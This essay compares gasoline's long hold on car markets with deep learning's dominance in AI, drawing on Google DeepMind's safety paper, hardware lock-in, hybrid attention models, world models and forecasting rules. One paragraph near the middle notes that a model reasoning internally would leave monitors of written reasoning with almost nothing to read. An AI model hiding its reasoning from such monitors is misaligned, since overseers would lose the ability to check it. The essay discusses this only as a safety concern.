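New companies can now enter the car market without an established partner. Companies that mainly make conventional cars still account for about 98% of conventional car sales, but only about 55% of sales in the growing electric market. Overall, they sell roughly seven of every eight new cars.

The new leaders are mostly Chinese. Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of the world's electric cars in 2025, and European and North American carmakers about 15% each. Tariffs protect established companies least in China, and these companies can't rely on other fast-growing markets to make up for their losses there, because Chinese brands are strong in those markets too.

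Some companies have lost money by moving toward electric cars too quickly, as well as by moving too slowly. In December 2025 Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges, mostly because it was cutting back its plans for battery-electric vehicles. The American market had grown more slowly than Ford expected when it invested, and had then lost its tax credits. A company can lose billions by misjudging the timing of a change, even if it is right about the direction.

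The newcomers are not secure either. Intense competition has squeezed profit margins in China, which is one reason its carmakers are so eager to export.

### Is gasoline losing its dominance for good?

Gasoline is losing its dominance, but so far Norway's new-car market is the only one where the loss is complete. A return to gasoline is very unlikely in China because electric cars make up the majority of sales there and most of them no longer need a subsidy to compete on price. The United States could stay mostly with gasoline for many years, since electric cars still cost more there and the federal government has stopped supporting them.

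If every government ended its support for electric cars tomorrow, sales would probably fall sharply in some countries and keep growing in others. A worldwide collapse like the one after 1914 would be unlikely, because China alone builds nearly 75% of all electric cars and has the factories to keep making them cheaply. The industry probably needed government support to reach this size, but policy now mainly affects how fast each country switches to electric cars.

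Gasoline and electric cars will share the market for a long time. The IEA projects that, without new policies, electric cars will make up about half of new car sales in 2035, and that as many as 510 million will be on the road, at most about a third of the world's cars. These projections depend on current policies and prices, both of which have changed a great deal in the past year.

The market could also stay divided permanently, with gasoline cars or plug-in hybrids surviving where people drive long distances, fuel is cheap or the power supply is unreliable. Electric cars can now do nearly everything gasoline cars can, so such a division seems less likely to last than it did in 1900. Norway will provide some early evidence after 2028, when buyers of battery-electric cars must pay the full value-added tax.

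## How closely does deep learning's position resemble gasoline's?

Deep learning's position resembles gasoline's most closely in the money, skills and equipment built up around it. But a rival to deep learning could spread faster than a rival to gasoline, because companies replace AI chips much sooner than people replace cars, and they can change the model behind a service without its users doing anything. How close the resemblance is also depends on what counts as a replacement, since a new type of neural network could displace today's models and still be a form of deep learning.

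### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plans on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They examine the evidence up to 2030, though they expect the paradigm to last longer. They don't discuss cars in this argument, so the parallels with gasoline are not theirs.

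Shah and colleagues define the paradigm very broadly. Their definition combines three ideas: developers make AI more capable by using more computation and data, learning and search turn those resources into abilities, and better algorithms make the process more efficient. (Search means trying out many possible moves or answers before choosing one.) Deep learning has been central to this work, but the definition doesn't require it. The assumption would still hold if another kind of neural network replaced the transformer, and arguably even if developers gave up neural networks for some other method of learning from data at scale. Their two examples of a real alternative are computer emulations of human brains and systems that make very little use of learning.

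Someone in 1900 could have made a similarly broad forecast that most cars would continue to burn fuel. The forecast would have been correct for more than a century, whether steam, gasoline or diesel won, but it wouldn't have helped a manufacturer choose between steam and gasoline engines.

The assumption could fail because progress stalls or because a rival takes over. Shah and colleagues think a stall is unlikely before 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and they find it plausible that this growth will continue. Algorithms also improved, so the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

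The gasoline engine also kept improving, which made it harder for rivals to match, but deep learning has been advancing much faster. The power per kilogram of American cars roughly quadrupled in a century, while the computation used in the largest training runs quadrupled every year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because computation is an input to deep learning and power is an output of a car. Still, a rival that takes ten years to develop would have to compete with whatever deep learning has become by then.

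### A lead in money and skills

Shah and colleagues say the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" over any rival that appears soon. Developers have planned years of spending around it, and a new paradigm probably couldn't use that investment as efficiently. Companies and universities have also trained a large workforce in its methods. The online education company Coursera alone had 6.8 million enrollments in AI-related courses in 2023.

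Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, some of which run for 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion is for orders of things like equipment and energy. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total overstates the amount committed to AI because some of it has nothing to do with data centers.

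Gasoline had similar support from refineries, filling stations and garages. But both technologies overtook rivals that had been ahead of them, so "first mover" isn't quite the right term for either. Steam and electric cars outnumbered gasoline cars in American production in 1900. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that most mainstream AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic. Researchers compiled knowledge and wrote explicit rules for reasoning with it. Students had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Neural networks eventually overtook symbolic AI, though its lead in skills and tools delayed them.

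Researchers are also quite willing to change fields. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) identified 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory in computer scientists' publication records from 1990 to 2025, about 54% of them into AI. The researchers most likely to move into AI were in mid-career and already fairly successful, so they were giving up some of the advantage of their earlier work.

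Car companies changed direction less easily. Aghion and colleagues' study of car patents found that a company's past work on engines led mainly to more work on engines. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because one is about individual researchers and the other is mostly about companies. Still, they suggest that expertise would protect deep learning only until a rival produced impressive results, and that many of the people who now work on deep learning would then probably switch.

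### Who would pay for an alternative?

As long as deep learning keeps improving, companies have less reason to fund alternatives. Shah and colleagues point out that an unproven approach is riskier and takes longer to pay off. If it succeeded, it could also make existing data centers and skills less valuable.

The history of batteries fits this argument well. Civilian battery research in the United States stagnated for decades after electric cars disappeared, and much of the later progress came from electronics companies.

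Shah and colleagues themselves raise the counterargument that a cheaper approach becomes more attractive as AI becomes more expensive to develop. Drawing on earlier research, they estimate that the cost of training leading models grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 80. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

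The patent study found this kind of effect in the car industry, where companies patented more clean technology when fuel prices rose. But AI's rising cost differs from a rise in gasoline prices because developers are buying far more computation while its unit price falls. If the computation used in training grows fourfold a year while the cost grows 2.4-fold, each unit gets about 40% cheaper every year. This is closer to Americans choosing heavier, more powerful cars than to the oil shock of 1973, when the same trip suddenly cost more.

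Even so, the total bill matters to anyone who can't pay it, so universities and small companies have the strongest reason to look for a cheaper method. The pressure may now be reaching larger companies too. Stanciuc reports that AI spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

### What the absence of a rival tells a forecaster

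Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, mature or new, that comes close to competing with the current paradigm. They add that this isn't conclusive, because paradigm shifts have happened many times before and nobody can know about all the research under way.

In almost any year between 1914 and 2010, someone who saw no good rival to gasoline among the electric cars on sale could have correctly predicted that gasoline would still dominate five years later. The lack of a good rival was much less useful for predicting the longer term. By 1996, for example, electronics companies were already using the kind of battery cell that later made electric cars practical.

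The evidence therefore supports Shah and colleagues' assumption up to 2030 better than it supports any forecast for 2040. It also suggests that a list of rival AI systems might omit the most important one, because people in another field could be developing its decisive part for another purpose.

### Llion Jones's complaint

Llion Jones, who named the transformer and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced it, thinks researchers now focus far too much on the architecture. In a talk reported by VentureBeat, he said that unprecedented money and talent had somehow narrowed AI research. Investors want returns, and academics choose safe projects they can publish quickly. A researcher doing standard work has to assume that three or four other groups are doing nearly the same thing.

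Jones compared the situation to the period just before 2017, when researchers kept making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time. The transformer soon made much of that work irrelevant. He fears that researchers are again refining one architecture while something better is "just around the corner".

Jones said that more people would be looking for something better if the current technology were worse. Shah and colleagues describe the same incentive, but they see it as a reason to expect the paradigm to continue, while Jones worries that it will cause researchers to miss a breakthrough.

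Jones isn't neutral, since he co-founded Sakana AI, which hopes to benefit from less conventional research. He also said that important work on transformers remained. One of Sakana's projects, the "continuous thought machine", adds a brain-like form of synchronization to neural networks, so even this alternative to the transformer is still deep learning.

Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that researchers' attention has narrowed. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million computer science papers and measured how unequally the keywords were used, on a scale from 0 (all keywords are equally common) to 1 (a single keyword accounts for everything). The figure was flat from 1990 to 2017, even after deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same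 period.

Much of the recent excitement is about language models. They became the most common topic across major AI conferences in 2024, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), and were the subject of about 1,296 papers in 2025. They also became one of the ten most common topics at a leading computer vision conference that had no papers on them before 2020.

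Neither study counts architectures, however. A paper about language models might propose a replacement for the transformer, and computer science as a whole could become more concentrated while AI researchers tried a wider range of methods. Lu and colleagues also find that AI research produced more new ideas after each breakthrough, though the increase then faded. They count a noun as an idea if it appears in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years, which is a crude measure.

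They conclude that a dominant paradigm uses up the variety of ideas its successor would have to come from. That is possible, and the decades-long neglect of battery research is a reasonable parallel. But battery research eventually recovered because another industry needed better batteries. Similarly, a narrower range of AI research might delay deep learning's successor without preventing it.

### The hardware lottery

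Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long delay before neural networks succeeded.

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the algorithms they needed for deep learning. But ordinary processors carried out instructions mostly one after another, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Some companies and laboratories built special computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Many were designed for symbolic programs, and none sold enough to pay for further development, because they had no consumer market.

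The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), which manufacturers had developed to draw images in video games. GPUs turned out to be very good at the calculations in neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Gasoline had similar luck, since lamp-oil dealers were already selling it when the first cars appeared. In both cases, an industry with other customers had already paid for the infrastructure.

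In other ways, deep learning's rise looks more like the electric car's return. Frank Rosenblatt had built a simple neural network machine, the perceptron, by 1958. For decades people knew about the idea but lacked a component that made it practical, until a consumer product supplied one, as video cameras and laptops did for the electric car. Hooker doesn't compare neural networks with cars, but her account fits the electric car's history well. It also suggests that today's losing approaches deserve some attention, since deep learning was once a losing approach too.

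The same kind of luck could now be working against other methods. Hooker describes capsule networks, neural networks meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her idea to text diffusion, in which a model produces a rough version of a whole passage and refines it in steps, and warns that chips designed for transformers could hold such methods back. But text diffusion and transformers aren't strict alternatives, because a text-diffusion model can itself use a transformer.

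In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, makes the stronger claim that transformers became the default for images and sound largely because they suited GPUs. To use a transformer on a picture, researchers cut the picture into small squares and treat them like the words in a sentence. Seol thinks that brain-inspired chips such as Loihi, whose parts stay inactive until a signal reaches them, might have led to quite different AI systems. But he acknowledges that GPUs' dominance doesn't prove that the alternatives were better.

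That concession matters because, as with Liebowitz and Margolis's objection about batteries, nobody can know what researchers would have found if they had developed brain-inspired chips as intensively as GPUs. Capsule networks are better evidence because someone built them and measured how slowly they ran, though even a fast capsule network might not have been useful.

Other researchers have connected these problems to the economics of lock-in. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) combines Hooker's idea with Arthur's work on path dependence. In her account, better chips allowed larger models, which increased demand and led to more software and still better chips. Gasoline cars and filling stations reinforced each other in much the same way. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) adds that a dominant architecture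 influences industry standards, teaching and research priorities.

A method that needs a new kind of chip also faces the same chicken-and-egg problem as hydrogen cars. Researchers can't show that the method works at scale without the chips, and manufacturers won't make the chips until someone does. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and that it made economic sense only if its use would last more than three years.

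### AI chips don't last as long as cars

Companies expect to replace AI chips long before drivers will have replaced the world's cars. The accounting estimates for servers come from Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, and the retirement ages from Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*

| | Years |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies' former estimates of a server's useful life | 3 to 4 |
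| Their current estimates | 5 to 6 |
| Time from a GPU's launch to its retirement by Google or Microsoft's cloud service | about 7 to 9 |
| Time to replace all the world's cars at current sales | about 20 |

The estimates of useful life are controversial because a longer life spreads a server's cost over more years and raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry says the estimates are too long. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing rapid progress in AI, while Meta raised its estimate for most servers to five and a half years.

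Zeoli's figures show that GPUs can stay in service longer than many critics assume. But the figures are measured from a GPU model's launch, so a chip bought two years later would have had a shorter working life. Even nine years is less than half the time it would take to replace the world's cars.

Growth makes the difference larger. New cars sold in a year amount to about 5% of the cars on the road. If a company doubles its computing capacity in a year, half of that capacity is less than a year old. A new kind of chip could account for most of the company's computing within a few years, even if every old chip kept working.

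Buildings and power connections last longer than servers. A 30-year lease on a data center could cover five or more generations of servers. The lease ties up a great deal of money, but it doesn't require anyone to keep using transformers.

### Many rivals could use the same data centers

An electric car couldn't use a gasoline pump, but many alternatives to the transformer could run in existing data centers. AI chips mainly speed up matrix multiplication, an operation that most neural networks depend on. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of these chips, covers their use with convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers. It also notes that chips increasingly include features for the transformer's attention operation, so the transformer has some advantage.

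The fuel network similarly gave the gasoline engine little protection against diesel and other engines that burned petroleum. So AI's infrastructure protects deep learning better than it protects the transformer. It protects most against methods that need different chips, and even those could use many of the same buildings and power connections.

AI companies may also find it easier to coordinate a change. A switch to electric cars needed several industries to invest at about the same time. Google, by contrast, designs AI chips, runs data centers, trains models and offers them to the public. It depends on outside chip factories and power suppliers, but it could make many of the necessary decisions by itself.

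A method that needed much less computation would be a harder case, because it could leave expensive data centers underused. Their owners would have a reason to resist it, as carmakers resisted California's quotas. But they could also use the savings to offer more AI. Schön and colleagues describe how Meta's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large gains in efficiency, because the gains encouraged new uses.

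### Users might not notice the change

Someone who buys an electric car has to learn where and when to charge it and plan long trips differently. A chatbot user, however, could keep typing questions into the same box after the company replaced the model behind it. If the answers were as good and as fast, the user would have no reason to care how the new model worked.

An AI company could move millions of people to a new kind of model in a single update. Electric cars took 15 years from the launch of the Leaf to reach a quarter of new-car sales, and each sale required a separate decision by a buyer. The AI company would still need time to develop, train and test the new model, but it wouldn't have to wait for its users' old models to wear out.

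Businesses may find a change of method harder to ignore. Schieferdecker warns that companies can come to depend on one AI provider as they build their software tools, tests and working methods around its models. This mostly ties them to the provider, which could still replace deep learning with another method. But if the new models behaved differently, customers might have to repeat their tests and rewrite their instructions, and some would ask to keep the old model for a while.

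### There is no battery price to watch

The electric car was a known rival from the start. Engineers in 1900 already knew it needed a better battery, and forecasters could later compare battery prices with what carmakers could afford.

Deep learning's successor may not exist yet. If it does, it could be one of many small research projects, and nobody knows which. In 1980 a carmaker could see that batteries were still far too heavy, but an AI company can't measure how far an unidentified method is from being ready. The absence of warning signs is therefore less reassuring for deep learning than it was for gasoline.

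### What would have to change?

When electric cars replaced gasoline cars, the car kept its wheels, body, seats and roads, and many of the same companies went on making it. AI could also change a great deal at one level and very little at another.

| Change in AI | Closest change in transport | What could carry over | Would Google DeepMind's assumption still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another neural network replaces the transformer | Diesel engines replace gasoline engines | Data centers, most chips, most skills | Yes |
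| Another way of learning from data at scale replaces neural networks | Batteries and motors replace engines | Buildings, power supply, training data, perhaps some chips | Probably, going by its wording |
| Developers stop relying on large-scale learning | Trains replace cars | Power supply and some buildings | No |

Deep learning has changed architectures fairly often. Recurrent networks were the leading architecture for language until transformers replaced them after 2017. In 2012 a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns across a whole image, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. By about 2020 transformers could outperform convolutional networks, though only after training on far more images. Deep learning became more dominant through both changes.

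On this record, the transformer's position is less secure than deep learning's. But the record is short, and the transformer already has more uses than either of its predecessors. Much more money also depends on it.

Combinations of methods make the levels harder to separate, as plug-in hybrids do for cars. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined neural networks with a hand-designed search procedure. Shah and colleagues include such systems in the current paradigm. If search or explicit rules gradually did more of the work, researchers could disagree for years about whether deep learning was still dominant.

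The level that matters for safety may also differ from the one that matters for investors. Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced the current one, but some safety methods could fail after a much smaller change. Suppose developers switched to a neural network that reasoned almost entirely internally and wrote down only the answer. Deep learning would still be dominant, and the same data centers could run the new model, but people who monitor a model's written reasoning would have almost nothing to read.

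## What could overturn deep learning, and how soon?

Other designs could replace the plain transformer within a few years, and mixed designs already have in some leading models. Deep learning itself has no close rival. A simple rule of thumb puts the chance of a successor to deep learning appearing within five years at about 25%, but little evidence supports the rule, and AI systems that help with AI research could change the pace.

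### Four things that helped the electric car

Four developments helped bring the electric car back. They overlap with Cowan and Hulten's six ways out of lock-in, and each could have a counterpart in AI. The table compares them with the return of neural networks, the closest precedent within AI.

| Condition | Electric cars | Neural networks before 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| One component holds the rival back | Batteries | Fast parallel computation |
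| Customers elsewhere pay to improve it | Buyers of video cameras, laptops and phones | Buyers of video games |
| Rules or prices make the incumbent bear a cost | Emission rules, fuel taxes, oil shocks | Nothing comparable |
| The rival wins somewhere first | Small cars in China | Image recognition |

### How neural networks came back

Neural networks, like the electric car, were held back for decades by the lack of one component. Makers of video-game chips eventually supplied the one neural networks needed, but somebody still had to bring those chips into AI research.

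In *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, Andrew Ng, who led research teams at Stanford and Google, recalls his early push to train neural networks on these chips, much as Tesla's engineers built a car around laptop cells in 2008. He says Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave his teams resources and turned the company toward deep learning long before most people thought it was a good idea. Ng wrote this as a tribute just after Huang resigned, so it may be generous.

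No law or tax pushed AI researchers toward neural networks, and they hardly needed one, because a graduate student could buy a gaming graphics card for a few hundred dollars and have results within months. An electric car cost thousands of dollars more than a gasoline car. Policy may therefore matter less for deep learning's successor than it did for electric cars, at least if the successor runs on existing chips.

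Neural networks also had a niche before their return. In the 1990s, American banks used them to read handwritten checks. This was a steady use, but it didn't require much larger networks, just as delivering milk in electric vans didn't require better batteries. The 2012 image-recognition contest had far more influence because the losing teams had been working on the same problem and could see how far behind they were.

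The missing component is easier to identify in hindsight. The winning network of 2012 also learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, and nobody had such a collection in the 1980s. A researcher in 1990 could reasonably have thought that neural networks needed more data or better algorithms, not faster chips. The methods that neural networks replaced were also a weaker incumbent than deep learning is now, because no company had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to them.

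### Hybrids are replacing parts of the transformer

The transformer's main weakness is that attention takes a lot of computation and memory in long texts. Attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 words needs about 500,000 comparisons and a text of a million words needs about 500 billion. The model also has to store information about every earlier word while it writes.

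Linear attention, the most successful alternative so far, keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new word. A text that is a thousand times longer then takes about a thousand times as much work, instead of a million times as much. But the model can't go back and look up a particular earlier word, so it loses any detail the summary leaves out.

Hybrid models combine the two, usually with linear attention in some layers and ordinary attention in others. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists several in use, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Chinese developers also borrow from one another. Li (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, describes GLM-5.3-Flash, which takes attention designs from two other companies and uses Kimi's in 34 of its 45 layers.

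The most impressive hybrid is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can handle a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. It also says K3's performance approaches that of Fable, Anthropic's leading model (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, 2026). *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters. The design therefore still works at nearly sixty times the size, whereas many promising architectures fail when scaled up.

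A shortage of chips probably encouraged this work. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to the model's training, treats limited computing power as the key to understanding K3. It infers that Moonshot had thousands of older Nvidia chips but no large installation of the newest systems. It credits K3's design with nearly 2.5 times the training efficiency, though the change in attention accounts for only part of that. Similarly, expensive fuel made European drivers more interested than Americans in fuel-efficient engines.

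These models still use ordinary attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers in hybrids help determine what information to look for, and ordinary attention looks it up. Similarly, a hybrid car still has an engine, although an electric motor does part of the work.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a larger sample. It reviews 59 model releases from 14 families and compares 11 of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Designs are becoming more varied and hybrids more common, but direct lookup of earlier words persists among the strongest models. The survey can't show that a model is good because of its attention design. It also marks models as undisclosed when their makers don't publish enough detail, so it is hard to say how far the leading American companies have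 moved away from the plain transformer.

Hybrid attention models meet most of the four conditions. They had an identifiable weakness to overcome, a shortage that made efficiency valuable, and an early use in processing long texts. They didn't need another industry's help because they run on the same chips as other deep learning models. But even if linear attention completely replaced standard attention, the models using it would still be deep learning models.

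### LeCun's world models

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. According to IBM, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion from investors including Toyota Ventures, Samsung and Nvidia. World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, also raised $1 billion.

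LeCun's method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and some video models learn by predicting every pixel. A JEPA first turns a scene into a short list of numbers and then predicts the list for the next moment. The list can leave out details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves in the background. A robot can use a JEPA to predict the results of different actions and choose the action that brings it closest to its goal.

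This approach has made its clearest progress in robot planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger pretrained systems. Seven months later, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) improved on it by training the model to predict scenes and propose actions at the same time. In ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. It did less well when the goal was farther away, succeeding 46.2% of the time on four tasks with goals 100 steps ahead, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

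These experiments compare one JEPA with another, so they don't show that JEPAs are better than transformers. LeWAM even uses transformer parts to make its predictions. On physical robots, LeWAM was competitive with established methods, which is respectable for such a small model but not a major advance.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, make a more direct comparison with language models by testing whether models that learn only from text organize the world in the same way as models that learn only from images. The test uses pictures with matching texts. For each pair, an image model picks the ten most similar pictures and a text model picks the ten most similar texts. The score is the average overlap between the two lists.

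A JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 18.4%, while Qwen2.5, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 15.4%. The choice of training examples made much of the difference. The JEPA learned from pairs of texts that described the same scene, so it had to learn what the texts had in common rather than their wording. With such pairs, it needed only 1/42 as many examples as next-word prediction to reach the same score.

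This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but on a narrow task that suits the JEPA. The JEPA learned from texts about web images, while the language models learned from text of every kind. It can't hold a conversation or write a program. To produce captions, the researchers connected their image models to an ordinary language model. Both researchers work at AMI Labs, so they have a stake in the result.

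World models are more likely than hybrids to have a separate market that could pay for their development. Makers of robots and cars need machines that can predict physical events, whether or not this ever improves chatbots. But nobody has established which single component, if any, keeps JEPAs from becoming general-purpose systems. Deep learning would remain central to AI even if JEPAs displaced next-word prediction.

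### Brain-inspired chips

Brain-inspired chips such as Loihi would be a bigger departure from existing hardware. They can save energy, so a plausible first market is small devices that must run for a long time on a battery.

Brain-inspired chips so far have no result comparable to Kimi K3's. The leading language models run on GPUs and similar chips, and no brain-inspired chip has a consumer market anywhere near as large as the one for video games. These chips are closer to the electric car of the 1970s, which had an obvious attraction but lacked customers rich or numerous enough to fund the progress it still needed.

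### Could rules or prices tip the balance?

Few laws now favor one way of building AI over another. Rules requiring safety tests or incident reports apply to world models as much as to transformers. Developers can usually comply by changing how they test and release their models, just as carmakers met exhaust limits by adding catalytic converters.

A limit on computation would be more like California's zero-emission rule. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that his findings favor regulations that restrict the computing power companies use for research. Such a limit would make efficient methods more valuable, but it could also make them harder to find, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. A government that wanted to encourage alternatives would have to allow enough computing power for those experiments.

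### Nine years for transformers, sixteen for deep learning

The blogger Scott Alexander has offered one of the few numerical estimates of when a successor will appear. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that a new paradigm could come quite soon, in reply to people who say that human-level AI needs one and must therefore be far off.

He bases his estimate on Lindy's law, which uses how long something has lasted to predict how much longer it will last. The transformer is nine years old, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. He therefore expects nine more years before an advance as important as the transformer and sixteen before one as important as deep learning. He gives a 25% chance that the first will come within three years, and the same chance that the second will come within five.

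The rule follows from one assumption, that we are equally likely to be at any point in the technology's period of dominance. Suppose that period will last *L* years in total and has lasted *T* years so far. Then the fraction already over, *T*/*L*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

Dominance will last at least *t* more years if *L* is at least *T* + *t*. That is the same as saying that the fraction already over is no more than *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since all fractions are equally likely, this number is also the probability:

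Chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The chance that no successor arrives within *t* years is 50% when *t* equals *T*, which gives medians of nine years for transformers and sixteen for deep learning. It is 75% when *t* is a third of *T*, so there is a 25% chance of a successor within 3 years for transformers and 5.3 years for deep learning.

| Years from 2026 | Chance that transformers still have no successor | Chance that deep learning still has no successor |
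|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 64% | 76% |
| 10 | 47% | 62% |
| 20 | 31% | 44% |
| 50 | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 8% | 14% |

The probabilities fall slowly. The rule gives deep learning a 14% chance of lasting another century, about as long as gasoline did.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 gives neural networks a median of 68 more years. Alexander also estimates when a new paradigm will appear, which may be long before it takes over. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991, 26 years before sales of engine-only cars peaked. Alexander expects a much shorter delay in AI because the leading companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method. That seems right for methods that can run on their present chips.

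### Would the rule have worked for gasoline?

Gasoline cars took the lead in 1902, and sales of cars with only an engine peaked in 2017. If we count that period as gasoline's dominance, it lasted 115 years. (The choice of 2017 is generous to the electric car, since most new cars still had engines.)

In 1912 gasoline had led for 10 years and would lead for another 105. Under the rule, its chance of lasting at least that much longer was 10/115, or about 9%. By 1996 it had led for 94 years and had only 21 left. The chance of its lead ending that soon was 21/115, or about 18%. A forecaster using the rule in 1912 would have expected gasoline's dominance to end much earlier than it did, and one using it in 1996 would have expected it to end much later.

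Neither result counts for or against the rule. Events with a probability of 9% or 18% happen quite often, and both figures come from the same 115 years. The figures also depend on which dates we pick. If we had applied the rule in mid-1959, halfway through that period, its median estimate would have been exactly right.

The rule gives a 50% chance that a technology's remaining time will be between a third of its present age and three times that age. For gasoline, this range would have been right from about 1931 to 1988, the middle half of its dominance. The range would be right for the middle half of any technology's dominance. If one dominated for only four years, it would be right from the end of the first year to the end of the third. A single history therefore can't show that the rule is wrong.

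A real test would need many dominant technologies, chosen without regard to how long they lasted, each examined at a single random date. About a quarter should then lose their dominance within a third of their age at that date. A fair list would be hard to compile because people mostly remember technologies that lasted very long or fell dramatically.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful for deep learning. People are asking about its future now because it is advancing quickly and costs so much. The rule also ignores everything else we know. A forecaster in 1912 could have seen that nearly all new cars ran on gasoline and that no better battery was close, and should have put the chance of gasoline's long survival above 9%.

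### Does a successor have to wait for a stall?

Alexander thinks AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals, until one works and progress resumes.

The oil shock of 1973 shows that an industry can need an alternative before a good one exists. Carmakers had several designs to try, but the electric cars of the time still ran on lead-acid batteries, and a few months of experiments could not have changed that. AI companies can test a new method much faster than carmakers could build a new factory, but they would face the same problem if every proposed method lacked something important.

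Deep learning could also lose its place while it is still improving, if an alternative improves faster. Gasoline engines were still getting better when electric cars began to take their market, but batteries had improved faster, with funding from other industries.

### Will AI find its own replacement?

AI is doing a growing share of AI research, so any forecast based on past decades could be too slow. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to its findings, summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

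The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

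If the main estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, so doubling the overall pace of improvement would require researchers to make discoveries two to three times as fast. Discoveries require labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments can't grow, the rate of discovery increases with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold increase needs four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

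Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would also have had good reason to run more experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so tripling the rate of discovery takes about 7.4 times as much labor if computing power stays fixed, but only 4.2 times as much if computing power doubles. Once he allows for extra computing power, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

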